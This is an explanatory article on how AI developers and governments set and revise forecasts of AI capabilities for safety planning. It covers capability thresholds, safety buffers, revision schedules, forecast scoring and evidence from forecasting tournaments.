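# How AI labs and governments keep their forecasts of AI capabilities up to date

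## What a capability forecast is and how safety decisions depend on it

A capability forecast is a dated statement of what AI systems will be able to do by a given time, ideally with a probability. An example is "There is a 30% chance that by the end of 2027 an AI system will be able to break into a well-defended company network without human help." A claim like "AI is becoming dangerous" is too vague to count, because nobody could ever say when it had turned out wrong. AI developers and governments need capability forecasts because they have to prepare for abilities that no system has yet. Many developers have published safety policies that set out part of this preparation. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, lists twelve of these policies. Nine of them use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that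 a developer or government defines in advance as requiring stronger safeguards.

Suppose a developer wants to protect its model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system, which a thief could copy) from a well-funded criminal group, and that the new hardware, access rules and staff will take six months to put in place. If a model dangerous enough to need that protection will arrive in October, the developer has to start in April. There is no such model to test in April, so the developer has to decide whether to start based on a forecast of what the October model will be able to do.

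Many safety policies are "if-then commitments", in which the developer applies certain measures if a model reaches a certain threshold. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) says these commitments fix who acts and how "without needing to predict when". That is true for a developer that will actually hold back a finished model for six months while it builds the safeguard, although foresight could have spared it the delay. A developer that would not wait, perhaps because its rivals won't, needs the forecast. So does a government preparing for models that it has no power to hold back.

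The example contains four elements common to all forecasting of this kind. The lead time, six months here, is how long it takes to put the safeguard in place once someone has decided to do so. The horizon is the time between making a forecast and the date it is about. The cadence is how often somebody revises the forecast. The owner is the person or body that makes the forecast, approves it and is accountable for it.

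A forecast's horizon must be at least as long as the lead time plus the gap between revisions. If the developer needs six months of lead time and revises its forecast every three months, today's forecast has to include any danger less than nine months away, because fewer than six months will remain at the next revision. With monthly revisions the horizon must be at least seven months, and with yearly revisions eighteen. It must also cover the time spent producing the forecast and agreeing what to do. A developer that revises less often therefore has to forecast further ahead and rely on older numbers between revisions. When Google DeepMind (2024), Google's AI laboratory, presented its safety framework, it similarly said it would run its tests often enough to have notice before a model reached a dangerous level.

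The forecast in this example helps only if someone is responsible for acting on it. The researcher who expects trouble in October may not control the hardware budget, and the executive who does may never hear about the forecast. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes companies that separate the people who test models from the people who decide what to do about the results. It recommends naming a decision-maker with the authority to stop a release, because when several teams share responsibility, nobody may end up taking it.

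### Evaluations, and the forecast inside "not yet"

An evaluation is a structured test of what an existing model can do in some domain, such as biology or computer security. A forecast is a prediction of what later models, or the same model used more skillfully, will be able to do. The distinction is much less clear in practice.

Suppose a developer tests a model in January, finds it below a capability threshold, and plans its next full test for July. It keeps its weaker safeguards until then. Meanwhile, it will train new models, and it and its users will find ways to get better work out of the old one through better prompts, extra training or software that lets the model use tools (called elicitation). The January score doesn't reflect any of these improvements. A "below threshold" verdict that has to hold until July therefore combines a measurement with a prediction of how much capabilities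 will improve in six months. A verdict that covers a single release, with a new test before anything changes, relies much less on prediction, though outsiders may still improve their tools in the meantime.

Some developers have made this hidden forecast explicit. A May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, since replaced, called for informal forecasts of whether further training and elicitation would raise test results before the next full round of testing. OpenAI's rules, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), apply to models that have reached its highest danger level and to those "forecasted to reach" it. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) builds the forecast into its tests through "alert thresholds", which are meant to flag when a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment.

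The safety buffer is the margin between the capability level that triggers an alert and the level that is dangerous. Google reserves the right to test more often, or to move the alert, if progress is fast enough to make the buffer too thin. Choosing the buffer's width is hard because it requires predicting how quickly models will cross it. The public change log of Anthropic's policy (Anthropic, 2026) includes an October 2024 admission that the company's tests in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish the sixfold scaling buffer its rules then mentioned. Anthropic had relied on observation and rough estimates because its techniques could not give confident predictions of that kind.

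Even the present can need predicting. Some of the most informative tests are human studies, in which people attempt a proxy for a harmful task with and without a model's help. The difference in their success is the model's "uplift". *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that such studies can take months, while models now advance week to week. By the time the results come in, developers may have moved on to another model. The paper proposes estimating uplift for new models from data on old ones, with a regression of the form

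U ≈ β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

where U is the uplift in one kind of harm, each B is a score on a public benchmark (a standard test that researchers run on many models), and each β is a weight that expresses how much a change in that score shifts the uplift. Automated benchmarks take days, so an estimate could follow soon after a model is ready. The difficulty is that the weights come from older models and there are few human studies to fit them to. The Frontier Model Forum also cautions that nobody can yet reliably predict how a gain on a particular benchmark translates into real-world ability.

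### Thresholds, leading indicators and saturation

A threshold gives forecasters something specific to predict if it is worded precisely enough. One of the thresholds in Anthropic's 2025 policy was the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Two careful judges could disagree about whether the same model's help was significant, and nobody can score a forecast whose outcome is in dispute. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* warns that disputes over where a threshold lies, or whether a model has crossed it, can also block coordinated action.

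*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) tries to derive common threshold definitions for all developers. For misuse, it starts from expected harm and proposes a minimum threshold for cyberattacks, though its numbers are very uncertain. For biology, it still lacks a key input: expert estimates of how much AI helps at each stage of an attack. A forecaster who gives a date for "the biological threshold" is therefore predicting something that developers have not yet finished defining.

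Since thresholds are hard to observe directly, forecasters look for leading indicators, which are measurements that change before the capability of concern arrives. The crudest is the scale of training, which developers often express as effective compute, or training computation adjusted for better algorithms. A fourfold increase in effective compute improves a model as much as training the original with four times the computation would. While a model is still in training, developers also run automated tests that need few resources, so they can catch a jump in capability early. The Frontier Model Forum also describes tasks that award partial credit. If one model completes five steps of a ten-step cyberattack and its successor completes eight, a test that counts only finished attacks gives both models zero, and a forecaster who relies on it will see no progress until a model completes the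 whole attack.

An indicator also stops being useful when it saturates, meaning that models score so high on it that it no longer registers improvement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, describes how this happened to MMLU, an exam for AI models in 57 subjects. When researchers introduced it in 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43% and human experts about 90%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, and many leading models then clustered in the high 80s. Anyone extending the MMLU curve from there would have wrongly concluded that progress had nearly stopped, because the test could no longer register it.

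### Three schedules for revising a forecast

A forecaster on a periodic schedule revises at fixed calendar intervals, like a household that redoes its budget every January. On an event-triggered schedule, the forecaster revises when a specified event occurs, as a household might redo its budget when somebody loses a job. For an AI developer, that event might be a new model or a jump in a measured score. On a rolling schedule, the forecaster revises whenever new evidence arrives, so a current estimate is always available. A navigation app does this when it recalculates the arrival time throughout a drive.

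A fixed schedule can miss changes between reviews, as when a household that sets its budget every January loses a salary in February. Event triggers catch only the events somebody thought to list, and a slow drift in prices may never set one off. For a developer, a test stops working as a trigger once models score near its maximum. Rolling revision requires constant monitoring, and when a forecast changes every day, it is hard to decide when to act on it.

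Organisations also combine fixed schedules with performance triggers. METR quotes the South Korean internet company Naver, which aims to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold. Naver's rule covers testing, but the same combination would work for forecasts.

Sarma and colleagues argue that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s. They want planners to track many indicators in real time, an approach closer to quantitative finance than to traditional technology forecasting. Their argument is based on how fast the field moves. Whether people who revise their forecasts more often also forecast better is a separate empirical question.

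### Fixed dates and fixed distances

Economists distinguish between fixed-event and fixed-horizon forecasts. *The perils of approximating fixed-horizon inflation forecasts with fixed-event forecasts* (2018), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, illustrates the difference with inflation. In a fixed-event forecast, the forecaster predicts inflation for the same period each month, such as the year 2017. A fixed-horizon forecast always looks the same distance ahead, so each month's forecast might cover the next twelve months.

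The choice matters for safety planning. Krüger and Plett (2024) note in *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts* that a fixed event gets easier to forecast as it approaches. Someone who predicts every month what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027 will tend to be more accurate in November 2027 than in January 2026, even if they haven't become more skilled. The forecast also becomes less useful over time. From July 2027 onwards, it gives less than six months' notice, which is too late for the developer with the six-month safeguard.

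A forecast that always covers the same length of time, such as the next twelve months, keeps a long enough horizon for planning, but its revisions are harder to interpret. If the stated chance of crossing a threshold "within twelve months" rises from 20% in January to 30% in April, the forecaster may have learned something, or the chance may have risen only because the window now ends three months later. Forecasters can mostly avoid this problem by giving probabilities for several dates. Readers can then compare the probabilities for one date across revisions to see whether the forecaster has changed their mind, and still have a date far enough ahead to plan by.

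### Scoring a forecast

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. The usual overall measure is the Brier score, which is the average of (p − o)² over all questions, where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

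Suppose two forecasters estimate the chance that a model will cross some threshold this year. One says 20%, the other says 70%, and a model crosses it. Scored by squared error, where lower is better, the first gets (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 and the second gets (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If no model had crossed it, they would have scored 0.04 and 0.49. One event is therefore weak evidence of who forecasts better, and a reliable comparison takes many questions. Over many questions, forecasters can expect their best score by giving honest estimates. If the true chance of an event is r, a forecaster who states p can expect a score of (p − r)² + r(1 − r). The second term comes from chance, and no forecaster can reduce it. The first term is zero only when the forecaster states the true chance.

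A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone decide which safeguards to build. Suppose models cross three of ten capability thresholds in a year. A forecaster who gave every threshold a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated, but has a Brier score of 0.21 and hasn't identified which thresholds are more likely to be crossed. One who gave 80% to the three that were crossed and 10% to the other seven was slightly underconfident, but has a much better score of 0.019. A good record also may not carry over to other kinds of question. Sarma and colleagues caution that people can be well calibrated on short, precise questions about AI and poorly calibrated on long, vague ones.

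A good update schedule produces forecasts that are accurate and arrive in time to inform a decision, but a more accurate forecast can arrive too late. Suppose that three months before a model crosses a threshold, one forecaster puts the chance at 95%, which earns an excellent score of 0.0025. Another forecaster put it at 40% seven months before the crossing, which earns a mediocre 0.36. Only the 40% forecast came early enough to put in place a safeguard that takes six months. Whether 40% was high enough to justify starting depends on what the safeguard costs and how bad the harm would be.

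A forecast that arrives early may still go unused. Sarma and colleagues observe that decision-makers have historically underused forecasts, partly because they can learn little from a bare probability about what their own choices would change. They add that AI systems have already passed several milestones that would have seemed remarkable a few years earlier, and that none of these led to a dramatic change in policy. In the example, the person who can pay for the developer's hardware needs to receive the forecast of October by April, and the forecast needs to explain what happens if the work starts late.

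## What theory says about when to revise a forecast and by how much

Revising a forecast takes effort, but a forecast left alone goes out of date. Engineers have long studied the same trade-off because they have to choose when a control system, such as one for a satellite or a paper mill, takes its next measurement.

The usual starting point is a random walk, a quantity that moves up or down by small, unpredictable amounts, each independent of the ones before. Suppose a forecaster publishes an estimate of the score that the best AI system will reach on some test by the end of the year. As new evidence comes in, the estimate the forecaster would give today wanders away from the published one, and a revision closes the gap. Only surprising evidence opens it again. If scores rise at exactly the pace the forecast assumed, there is nothing to revise, however fast that pace is.

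### Calendar or trigger

Bernhardsson and Åström (1999), in *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems*, compared two ways of timing corrections to a random walk. In units where the expected squared gap grows by 1 per unit of time, a periodic schedule with interval T lets it rise linearly from 0 just after a correction to T just before the next one, so its average is T/2.

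On an event-triggered schedule, the forecaster revises whenever the gap reaches a set distance d in either direction. The expected squared gap still grows by 1 per unit of time, and it equals d² at the moment of revision, so the average wait between revisions must be d². During the wait the gap is usually small, because every revision returns it to zero and it never gets past d. The chance of finding it at a particular size x falls off in a straight line on both sides of zero, with density

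f(x) = (d − |x|)/d² for x between −d and d.

The average of x² under this density is d²/6.

For a fair comparison, both schedules should use the same number of revisions on average, which requires T = d². The mean squared error is then T/2 for the calendar and T/6 for the trigger, which is one third as large.

Suppose surprises move the estimate by about 10 points in a typical month, which is a variance of 100 per month. A forecaster who revises every three months has a mean squared error of 150, or a typical error of about 12 points. One who revises whenever the gap between the forecast and the estimate reaches 17.3 points also revises every three months on average, but has a mean squared error of 50, or a typical error of about 7 points. With a larger threshold, the second forecaster could revise only every nine months on average and have the same 12-point error as the first. The second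 method does better because it skips revisions when the estimate has barely moved and makes them sooner when it has moved a lot.

Bernhardsson and Åström also report a larger advantage, of 4.7 to 1, but part of it comes from a difference in how the two controllers act between measurements, while the 3-to-1 figure reflects only the schedule. According to *Innovation-Based Sampling for New Information* (2026), later researchers proved that triggering samples by the size of the deviation is the best possible rule for this problem when the average number of samples is limited and the estimate stays constant between samples.

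If revisions took no time or effort, a rolling schedule would beat both the calendar and the trigger, since the forecaster could update the forecast as soon as it went out of date. In practice a revision takes time to produce. *Remote Estimation of the Wiener Process over a Channel with Random Delay* (Sun, Polyanskiy and Uysal-Biyikoglu, 2017) added a delay between taking a sample and delivering it. Delay makes both schedules worse by about the same amount, so it shrinks the trigger's relative advantage. In the example above, a one-month delay raises the calendar's mean squared error from 150 to 250 and the trigger's from 50 to about 153, so the ratio between them falls from 3 to about 1.6.

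They also studied the case where the number of samples is unlimited but each one must arrive before the next can be sent. Surprisingly, it is better to wait until the quantity has moved than to send a new sample the moment the last one arrives. A forecasting team has the same problem if it starts a new month-long revision as soon as it finishes the last one. If nothing has changed, the team spends the month confirming old numbers and can't respond to news that arrives in the second week. Rolling revision therefore makes most sense when each revision is quick.

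The trigger's advantage over a calendar also shrinks as a forecaster tracks more scores. Suppose the forecaster tracks n independent, equally volatile scores and revises all the forecasts together when the scores' combined distance from them (the square root of the summed squared gaps) reaches d. The average wait is then d²/n, and the total mean squared error is nd²/(2(n + 2)), compared with d²/2 for a calendar with the same number of revisions. The calendar's error is therefore (n + 2)/n times the trigger's, which is 3 times for one score, 2 times for two and 1.2 times for ten.

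A badly chosen trigger can even produce more error than revising on a fixed schedule. Meister and Allgöwer (2023), in *Performance implications of different p-norms in level-triggered sampling*, showed that this happens with enough signals if the trigger responds to the largest single deviation instead of the combined distance. The likely reason is that a surprise in one of fifty independent signals carries no information about the other forty-nine. Those forty-nine are therefore revised at arbitrary, irregular times, and irregular gaps produce more error than equal gaps of the same average length. An AI developer that reopens its whole forecast whenever any one benchmark jumps is using this kind of trigger. It would do better to revise only the forecasts that the benchmark bears on. Benchmark scores tend to rise together, though, so the extra error should be smaller than it would be for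 independent signals.

### When watching is expensive

The 3-to-1 result assumes that somebody watches the signal continuously and so notices as soon as the gap reaches d. Bernhardsson and Åström found that periodic checks work nearly as well if they are much more frequent than the revisions. Checking that often is realistic for automated benchmarks but not for human uplift studies.

Reis (2005), in *Inattentive Producers*, considered a firm that must pay to find out whether its plans are out of date. The firm does best to choose the date of its next review when it finishes the current one. Even a large surprise in between doesn't bring that date forward, because the firm would have to pay to notice it.

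A simple version of the calculation gives the length of the interval. Let K be the cost of a review, σ² the variance that surprises add per month, and B the monthly harm from each unit of squared error. A forecaster who reviews every T months pays

K/T + Bσ²T/2

per month on average. The first term falls as reviews become rarer and the second rises. The total is lowest at

T = √(2K/(Bσ²)).

If four months is the right interval between reviews today, it should fall to two months when typical surprises double in size or a review costs a quarter as much. Because the interval depends on the square root of the cost, cutting the cost by 99% shortens the interval by only 90%, from four months to about twelve days.

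Reis argues that working out what new information means for a plan often takes the most effort, even when the information itself is as easy to get as a baker's count of the loaves she sold today. This seems right for AI. Anyone can look up a new score on a public cybersecurity test, but a specialist may need a week to decide whether it changes the chance of a dangerous model by October.

Alvarez, Lippi and Paciello (2010), in *Optimal price setting with observation and menu costs*, put both kinds of cost into one model. A shop pays once to find out whether its price is still right and again if it changes the price. If only looking is expensive, the best schedule is a calendar with equal intervals. If looking is free and only changing is expensive, the best schedule is a trigger. When both cost something, the shop should look on planned dates, change the price only if the gap is large, and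 choose the next date according to the gap it finds. For a gap of size g that is too small to act on, the time until the next look is

τ(g) = τ₀ − (g/σ)²,

where τ₀ is the longest interval, which applies when the price is exactly right or the shop has just corrected it. With τ₀ at six months and σ at 10 points, a gap of 10 points means looking again in five months. A gap of 20 points, if that is still too small to justify a change, means looking again in two.

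AI developers also face both costs. A full assessment is expensive, and so is changing the plan, which may require new hardware orders, new staff and a new release date. The model of Alvarez and colleagues suggests that developers should monitor cheap measurements continuously and act when one crosses a preset threshold. It also suggests scheduling expensive assessments in advance, at shorter intervals as the estimate nears a level that would change the plan.

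### How long a safety buffer lasts

Mean squared error penalizes overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally, but underestimates are usually worse for safety. A developer cares less about its average error than about whether a model can become dangerous before the next check, which depends on the safety buffer.

If a buffer is a factor b in effective compute, and effective compute grows g-fold per year, the buffer lasts

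12 × ln b / ln g months.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy gives an illustrative figure for g. In its example, a year of ordinary progress triples both computation and algorithmic efficiency, so effective compute grows ninefold. If the pace of progress doubles, one year brings what used to take two, so effective compute grows 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

| Pace of progress | Growth in six months | A 4-fold buffer lasts | A 6-fold buffer lasts |
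|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (9-fold a year) | 3-fold | 7.6 months | 9.8 months |
| Doubled (81-fold a year) | 9-fold | 3.8 months | 4.9 months |

Suppose a developer has a 4-fold buffer and tests every six months. In the worst case, a model scores just below the alert on one test. At the ordinary pace, its successors have advanced 3-fold by the next test, which is still inside the buffer. At the doubled pace, they have advanced 9-fold by then and passed the dangerous level more than two months earlier, so the same six-month interval is no longer safe.

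This calculation covers only detection. If the developer won't pause while it builds its safeguards, the buffer has to cover the testing interval plus the lead time. With a lead time of three months, a 4-fold buffer is enough if the developer tests every 4.6 months at the ordinary pace, or roughly every three and a half weeks at the doubled pace. With a lead time of six months, the developer would have to test every 1.6 months at the ordinary pace, and no testing interval is short enough at the doubled pace. Keeping both a six-month interval and a six-month lead time would require a 9-fold buffer at the ordinary pace and an 81-fold buffer at the doubled pace. The 81-fold buffer would set the alert two years of ordinary progress below the danger, so it would produce many false alarms if progress slowed.

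Measurement errors also use up the buffer. If testers fail to draw out a model's full capability, and that capability is 1.5 times what its score suggests, a 4-fold buffer is really 2.7-fold. Even at the ordinary pace, that lasts 5.4 months, less than the six-month interval.

Uncertainty about the pace is harder to handle, because planning for the average can be misleading. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance of the ordinary pace and a 20% chance of the doubled pace. The average is 1.2 times the ordinary pace, and a 4-fold buffer would last 6.3 months at that rate. A six-month interval between tests would still leave a 20% chance that the test comes too late, because the buffer lasts only 3.8 months at the doubled pace. The developer has to decide how large a chance of a late test it will accept, and then choose an interval short enough to stay within that limit.

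Testing after a set amount of growth, instead of a set number of months, solves part of this problem. A developer that tests after every 4-fold increase in effective compute will test twice as often when that compute grows twice as fast. This only works for progress that the developer can measure. Anthropic's May 2025 policy combined a 4-fold trigger with a six-month limit because the company had no metric for gains from fine-tuning and better elicitation.

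A growth trigger also has to go off early enough to cover the lead time. With a 4-fold buffer and three months of lead time, the developer needs to act after 2.3-fold growth at the ordinary pace, because the model will grow another 1.7-fold while the safeguards are put in place. At the doubled pace, the model will grow another 3-fold in that time, so the developer must act after only 1.3-fold growth. A developer that switches from a calendar to a growth trigger therefore still has to forecast the pace to set the trigger.

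### Why nobody should be able to predict a good forecaster's next revision

Once the forecaster has decided to revise, the remaining question is how far to move. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of some event at 30% and expects to say 40% next month. If they already have grounds to expect 40%, they should say 40% now. The average of all the forecasts they might give next month, weighted by how likely each is, has to equal the one they give today:

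E[pₜ₊₁] = pₜ,

where pₜ is the current probability and E means the expected value given everything the forecaster knows.

Under this rule, a rise and a fall can have different probabilities. A forecaster who gives a 12% chance that a model will cross some threshold this year will probably lower that number a little each month that no model crosses it. These many small reductions balance the small chance of a jump to 100%. The rule applies only to fixed-event forecasts, since forecasts over a moving window can drift predictably.

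If a forecast already uses all the available information, its past revisions should not help predict the next one. *Forecasting Efficiency* (Nordhaus, 1987) tested this on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and found a positive correlation between successive revisions in 50 of 51 tests. Upward revisions tended to follow upward revisions, which means the forecasters were responding to news gradually. The earlier *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters* (Nordhaus and Durlauf, 1984) found a pattern that fits a dislike of large, rapid changes that might look inconsistent.

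A professional forecaster may have good reasons to revise gradually and avoid looking erratic, but gradual revision delays anyone who is waiting for the forecast to pass a threshold before acting. Suppose new evidence in January justifies raising a forecast from 20% to 60%, and a developer will start work on a safeguard when the forecast reaches 50%. If the forecaster raises it by 10 percentage points a month, starting in January, it reaches 50% in March, and the developer starts two months later than the evidence justified.

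### Testing a record of revisions

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) developed a related test based on the size of the revisions. They measure movement by squaring each change in the probability and adding up the squares. For a sound forecaster, the expected total movement from the first forecast until the answer is known equals p(1 − p), where p is the first forecast.

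The expected next forecast equals the current one, so the expected squared change at each step equals the expected increase in the square of the forecast. Adding up all the steps leaves the expected square of the final forecast minus the square of the first, p². The final forecast is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so it equals its own square, and its expected value is p. The expected total of the squared changes is therefore p − p², or p(1 − p).

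Suppose a forecaster's probabilities for an event run 0.20, 0.25, 0.40, 0.70 and 1.00. The changes are 0.05, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.30, and the sum of their squares is

0.0025 + 0.0225 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.205.

The expected total for a first forecast of 0.20 is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The path contains slightly more movement than that. A forecaster who did everything right could easily have produced it, even though it looks sluggish because every revision goes up and a quicker forecaster might have reached 1.00 sooner.

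For example, suppose the question is whether a model will complete a four-stage cyberattack exercise in a single attempt. Its chances of passing each stage, given that it has passed the earlier ones, are 80%, 62.5%, 57% and 70%, so its chance of completing the exercise is 20%. A perfect forecaster starts at 20% and moves to 25%, 40%, 70% and finally 100% as the model passes each stage. If the model fails a stage, the forecast drops to zero.

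| Result of the attempt | Chance | Total squared movement |
|---|---|---|
| Fails at stage 1 | 20% | 0.040 |
| Fails at stage 2 | 30% | 0.065 |
| Fails at stage 3 | 21.4% | 0.185 |
| Fails at stage 4 | 8.6% | 0.605 |
| Passes all four | 20% | 0.205 |

The probability-weighted average is 0.16, as the theory requires. One attempt in five produces the steadily rising path. Someone who saw only that path might accuse the forecaster of reacting too slowly, when the forecast kept rising because the model kept succeeding.

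Augenblick and Rabin prove a more general version of this point. A single path can move too much to be believable. If a sound forecaster starts at 50%, for instance, the chance that total movement exceeds 2.69 is at most 5%. Too little movement can't rule out a path in the same way, because some situations naturally produce a long series of tiny steps to the right answer.

A record of many questions is much more informative than a record of one. If the forecaster is sound, some forecasts will rise step by step to a yes, and others will rise for a while and then collapse. In the cyberattack example, four attempts in five should end at zero. If rises are consistently followed by further rises, and falls by further falls, across many questions, the forecaster is under-reacting. Total movement, the sum of the squared changes, will also tend to be too small. A single step from 20% to 60% adds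 0.16 to the total, but four steps of 10 points add only 0.04.

Augenblick and Rabin suggest, as a rule of thumb, using their main test only when the total movement in the data is at least 3. Each question that starts at 20% contributes 0.16 on average, so about nineteen of them should be enough, which is a manageable number. *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (1997) similarly found that pooling several events makes Nordhaus's test more powerful when there are few forecasts of each event.

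Both approaches are harder to apply to AI because the questions aren't independent. If progress speeds up one spring, a forecaster may have to raise the probabilities for fifty benchmarks, then raise them all again when it speeds up further in the summer. Those hundred revisions may reflect only two surprises, so they could be weaker evidence of under-reaction than a hundred independent revisions would be. A convincing record would have to cover several years, including some in which progress was slower than people expected.

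People sometimes over-react, too. Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to more than three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found that the forecasts moved about 20% more than they should have. Random noise in the stated probabilities would also add movement, but they calculate that the noise would have to be implausibly large to explain the result.

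*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) offers one way to reconcile these findings. In an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, people changed their beliefs too much in response to weak evidence and too little in response to strong evidence. If forecasters of AI behave the same way, those who revise on a rolling basis will probably make too much of small items, such as a new benchmark score or a rumour about a training run. Those who revise only after a major event will probably not revise enough.

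### What a clean record can hide

A forecaster can pass these tests and still update far too slowly. Augenblick and Rabin point out that a forecaster who misses a piece of evidence altogether, but responds correctly to the rest, will still have the right amount of movement on average. The same is true of somebody who publishes only every second forecast. An organisation that revises once a year could therefore pass the tests while its published numbers are eleven months out of date. The tests check how far forecasters move when they revise, so they don't help in deciding how often to revise.

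Some efficiency tests require repeated forecasts of the same event. *Rational expectations and fixed event forecasts*, a Bank of England study of UK inflation, used about 23 monthly forecasts of each of seven fixed events, and notes that these tests are impossible when the target keeps moving. If a developer publishes only twelve-month-ahead forecasts, outsiders cannot run these tests, because each new forecast has a later target date.

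Publishing only a best guess of a date creates a similar problem. Suppose a forecaster's expected year for some capability goes from 2030 to 2028 and then to 2031. Augenblick and Rabin prove that no amount of movement in an expected value is suspicious in itself, because a very uncertain forecaster may have good reason to make large changes. Readers would also need to know how uncertain the forecaster was to judge whether the changes were too large. A probability that the capability will arrive by a fixed date includes that information, since a yes-or-no outcome with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p).

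### Jumps, saturated tests and forecasts that change the outcome

AI progress can skip levels, unlike a random walk, which can't get from 10 to 30 without passing through 20 and so always sets off an event trigger placed there. If a developer's next model has ten times the effective compute of the last one, no finished model exists at the 4-fold point, and the developer can only detect the crossing by testing during training. A new training method could produce a similar jump with no increase in compute. After a jump, an event trigger brings a faster response than a calendar, but the lead time is already gone. The only ways to prepare are to make the buffer larger than the biggest plausible step or to forecast the chance of a jump in advance.

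An event trigger can stop working when scores on a test approach the maximum. For example, a trigger set to a 5-point rise can never go off again once the best score reaches 97%. A calendar review would give someone a chance to notice that the test no longer works, so an event trigger should come with a deadline for reviewing the forecast even if the trigger hasn't gone off. The trigger should also expire when scores get close to the maximum, so that the forecast's owner has to choose a harder test.

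The sampling models also assume that observing a quantity doesn't change it. Sun and colleagues state explicitly that the sampling policy doesn't affect the random walk in their model. But a capability forecast can change the outcome it predicts. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that a developer's model will cross a threshold by December, and the developer responds by postponing the training run. No model crosses the threshold, and the forecaster gets a poor Brier score of 0.49 even though the forecast was useful. A forecast can also make the outcome more likely, if a rival reads it and speeds up.

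A forecaster could predict the response to a forecast and include it in the number, but then a reader who sees 25% can't tell whether the danger is small or the forecaster expects somebody to deal with it. A reader who assumes the danger is small may cancel the work the forecaster was counting on. A safer approach is to give a separate probability for each possible decision, such as 70% if training goes ahead as planned and 25% if the developer delays it until spring. However, nobody can score the forecast for the option the developer rejects, because its result is never observed.

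## What forecasting tournaments show about updating and horizon

Much of the evidence on how people revise forecasts comes from forecasting tournaments, competitions that show which people, teams or algorithms give the most accurate probabilities (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014, *Forecasting Tournaments*). The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a large tournament from 2011 to 2015. Five university-based groups competed to forecast world events, and the Good Judgment Project, a team based mainly at the University of Pennsylvania, won.

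The project began its first year with 2,246 volunteers, who needed a bachelor's degree and had to take about two hours of psychological and political tests. IARPA chose the questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device between January 9 and April 1, 2012. A typical question stayed open for three to four months, and people could change their forecasts as often as they liked until it closed.

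The tournament's Brier score added up the squared errors for every possible answer. For a yes-or-no question, it therefore ranged from 0 to 2, twice the range of the simpler version that scores only one answer, and someone who always answered 50% scored 0.5. Each forecast counted again every day until the forecaster replaced it, so an outdated forecast kept worsening the forecaster's score.

### What training and teamwork added

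In experiments within the tournament, the project's researchers randomly assigned people to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*). The most effective training took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened before, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Team members shared news and criticised each other's reasoning on a website.

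After the first year, the researchers also put the top 2% of forecasters, 60 people they called superforecasters, into five elite teams. The second-year scores below come from questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
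| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle weeks, training lowered the scores of people working alone by 8%, teamwork lowered untrained people's scores by 18%, and the two together lowered them by 28%. The researchers assigned people to these conditions at random, so the differences are good evidence of cause and effect. The effects of training and teamwork remained after the researchers accounted for how many forecasts people made and when they started, so more frequent revision can't be the whole explanation.

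The superforecasters' scores were about half those of untrained people working alone, but this comparison is harder to interpret. The researchers selected the superforecasters for their record and put all of them into elite teams. No equally good forecasters were left working alone, so nobody can say how much of the advantage came from talent and how much came from working with other superforecasters.

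### Small, frequent revisions

*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) examined the traits and habits of accurate forecasters among 743 people who answered questions in both of the first two years. The number of forecasts a person made per question correlated most strongly with their Brier score (−0.49). The correlation is negative because lower scores are better. The correlations were weaker for time spent thinking before a forecast and working in a team (−0.30 each), intelligence and political knowledge (−0.22 each), and training (−0.17).

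*Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) then used all four years of data to separate how often people revised their forecasts from how much they changed them. The main sample was 515 people working alone on 481 questions. The average person made two forecasts per question, the original and one revision, and changed the forecast by 20 percentage points when revising. The researchers split each person's questions at random, measured their updating habits on one half and scored their accuracy on the other, so a lucky run on a few questions couldn't produce both the habit and the good score.

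Dividing people at the median for each habit gives four groups, with these average Brier scores:

| | Small revisions | Large revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 0.292 | 0.374 |
| Infrequent | 0.394 | 0.432 |

Forecasters who made small, frequent revisions were the best calibrated and the best at telling events that would happen from events that wouldn't. Re-entering the same number didn't count as a revision, and forecasters who often re-entered theirs were slightly less accurate than those who rarely did. An organisation that holds frequent reviews and reaffirms its old forecast each time shouldn't expect the benefits of frequent updating.

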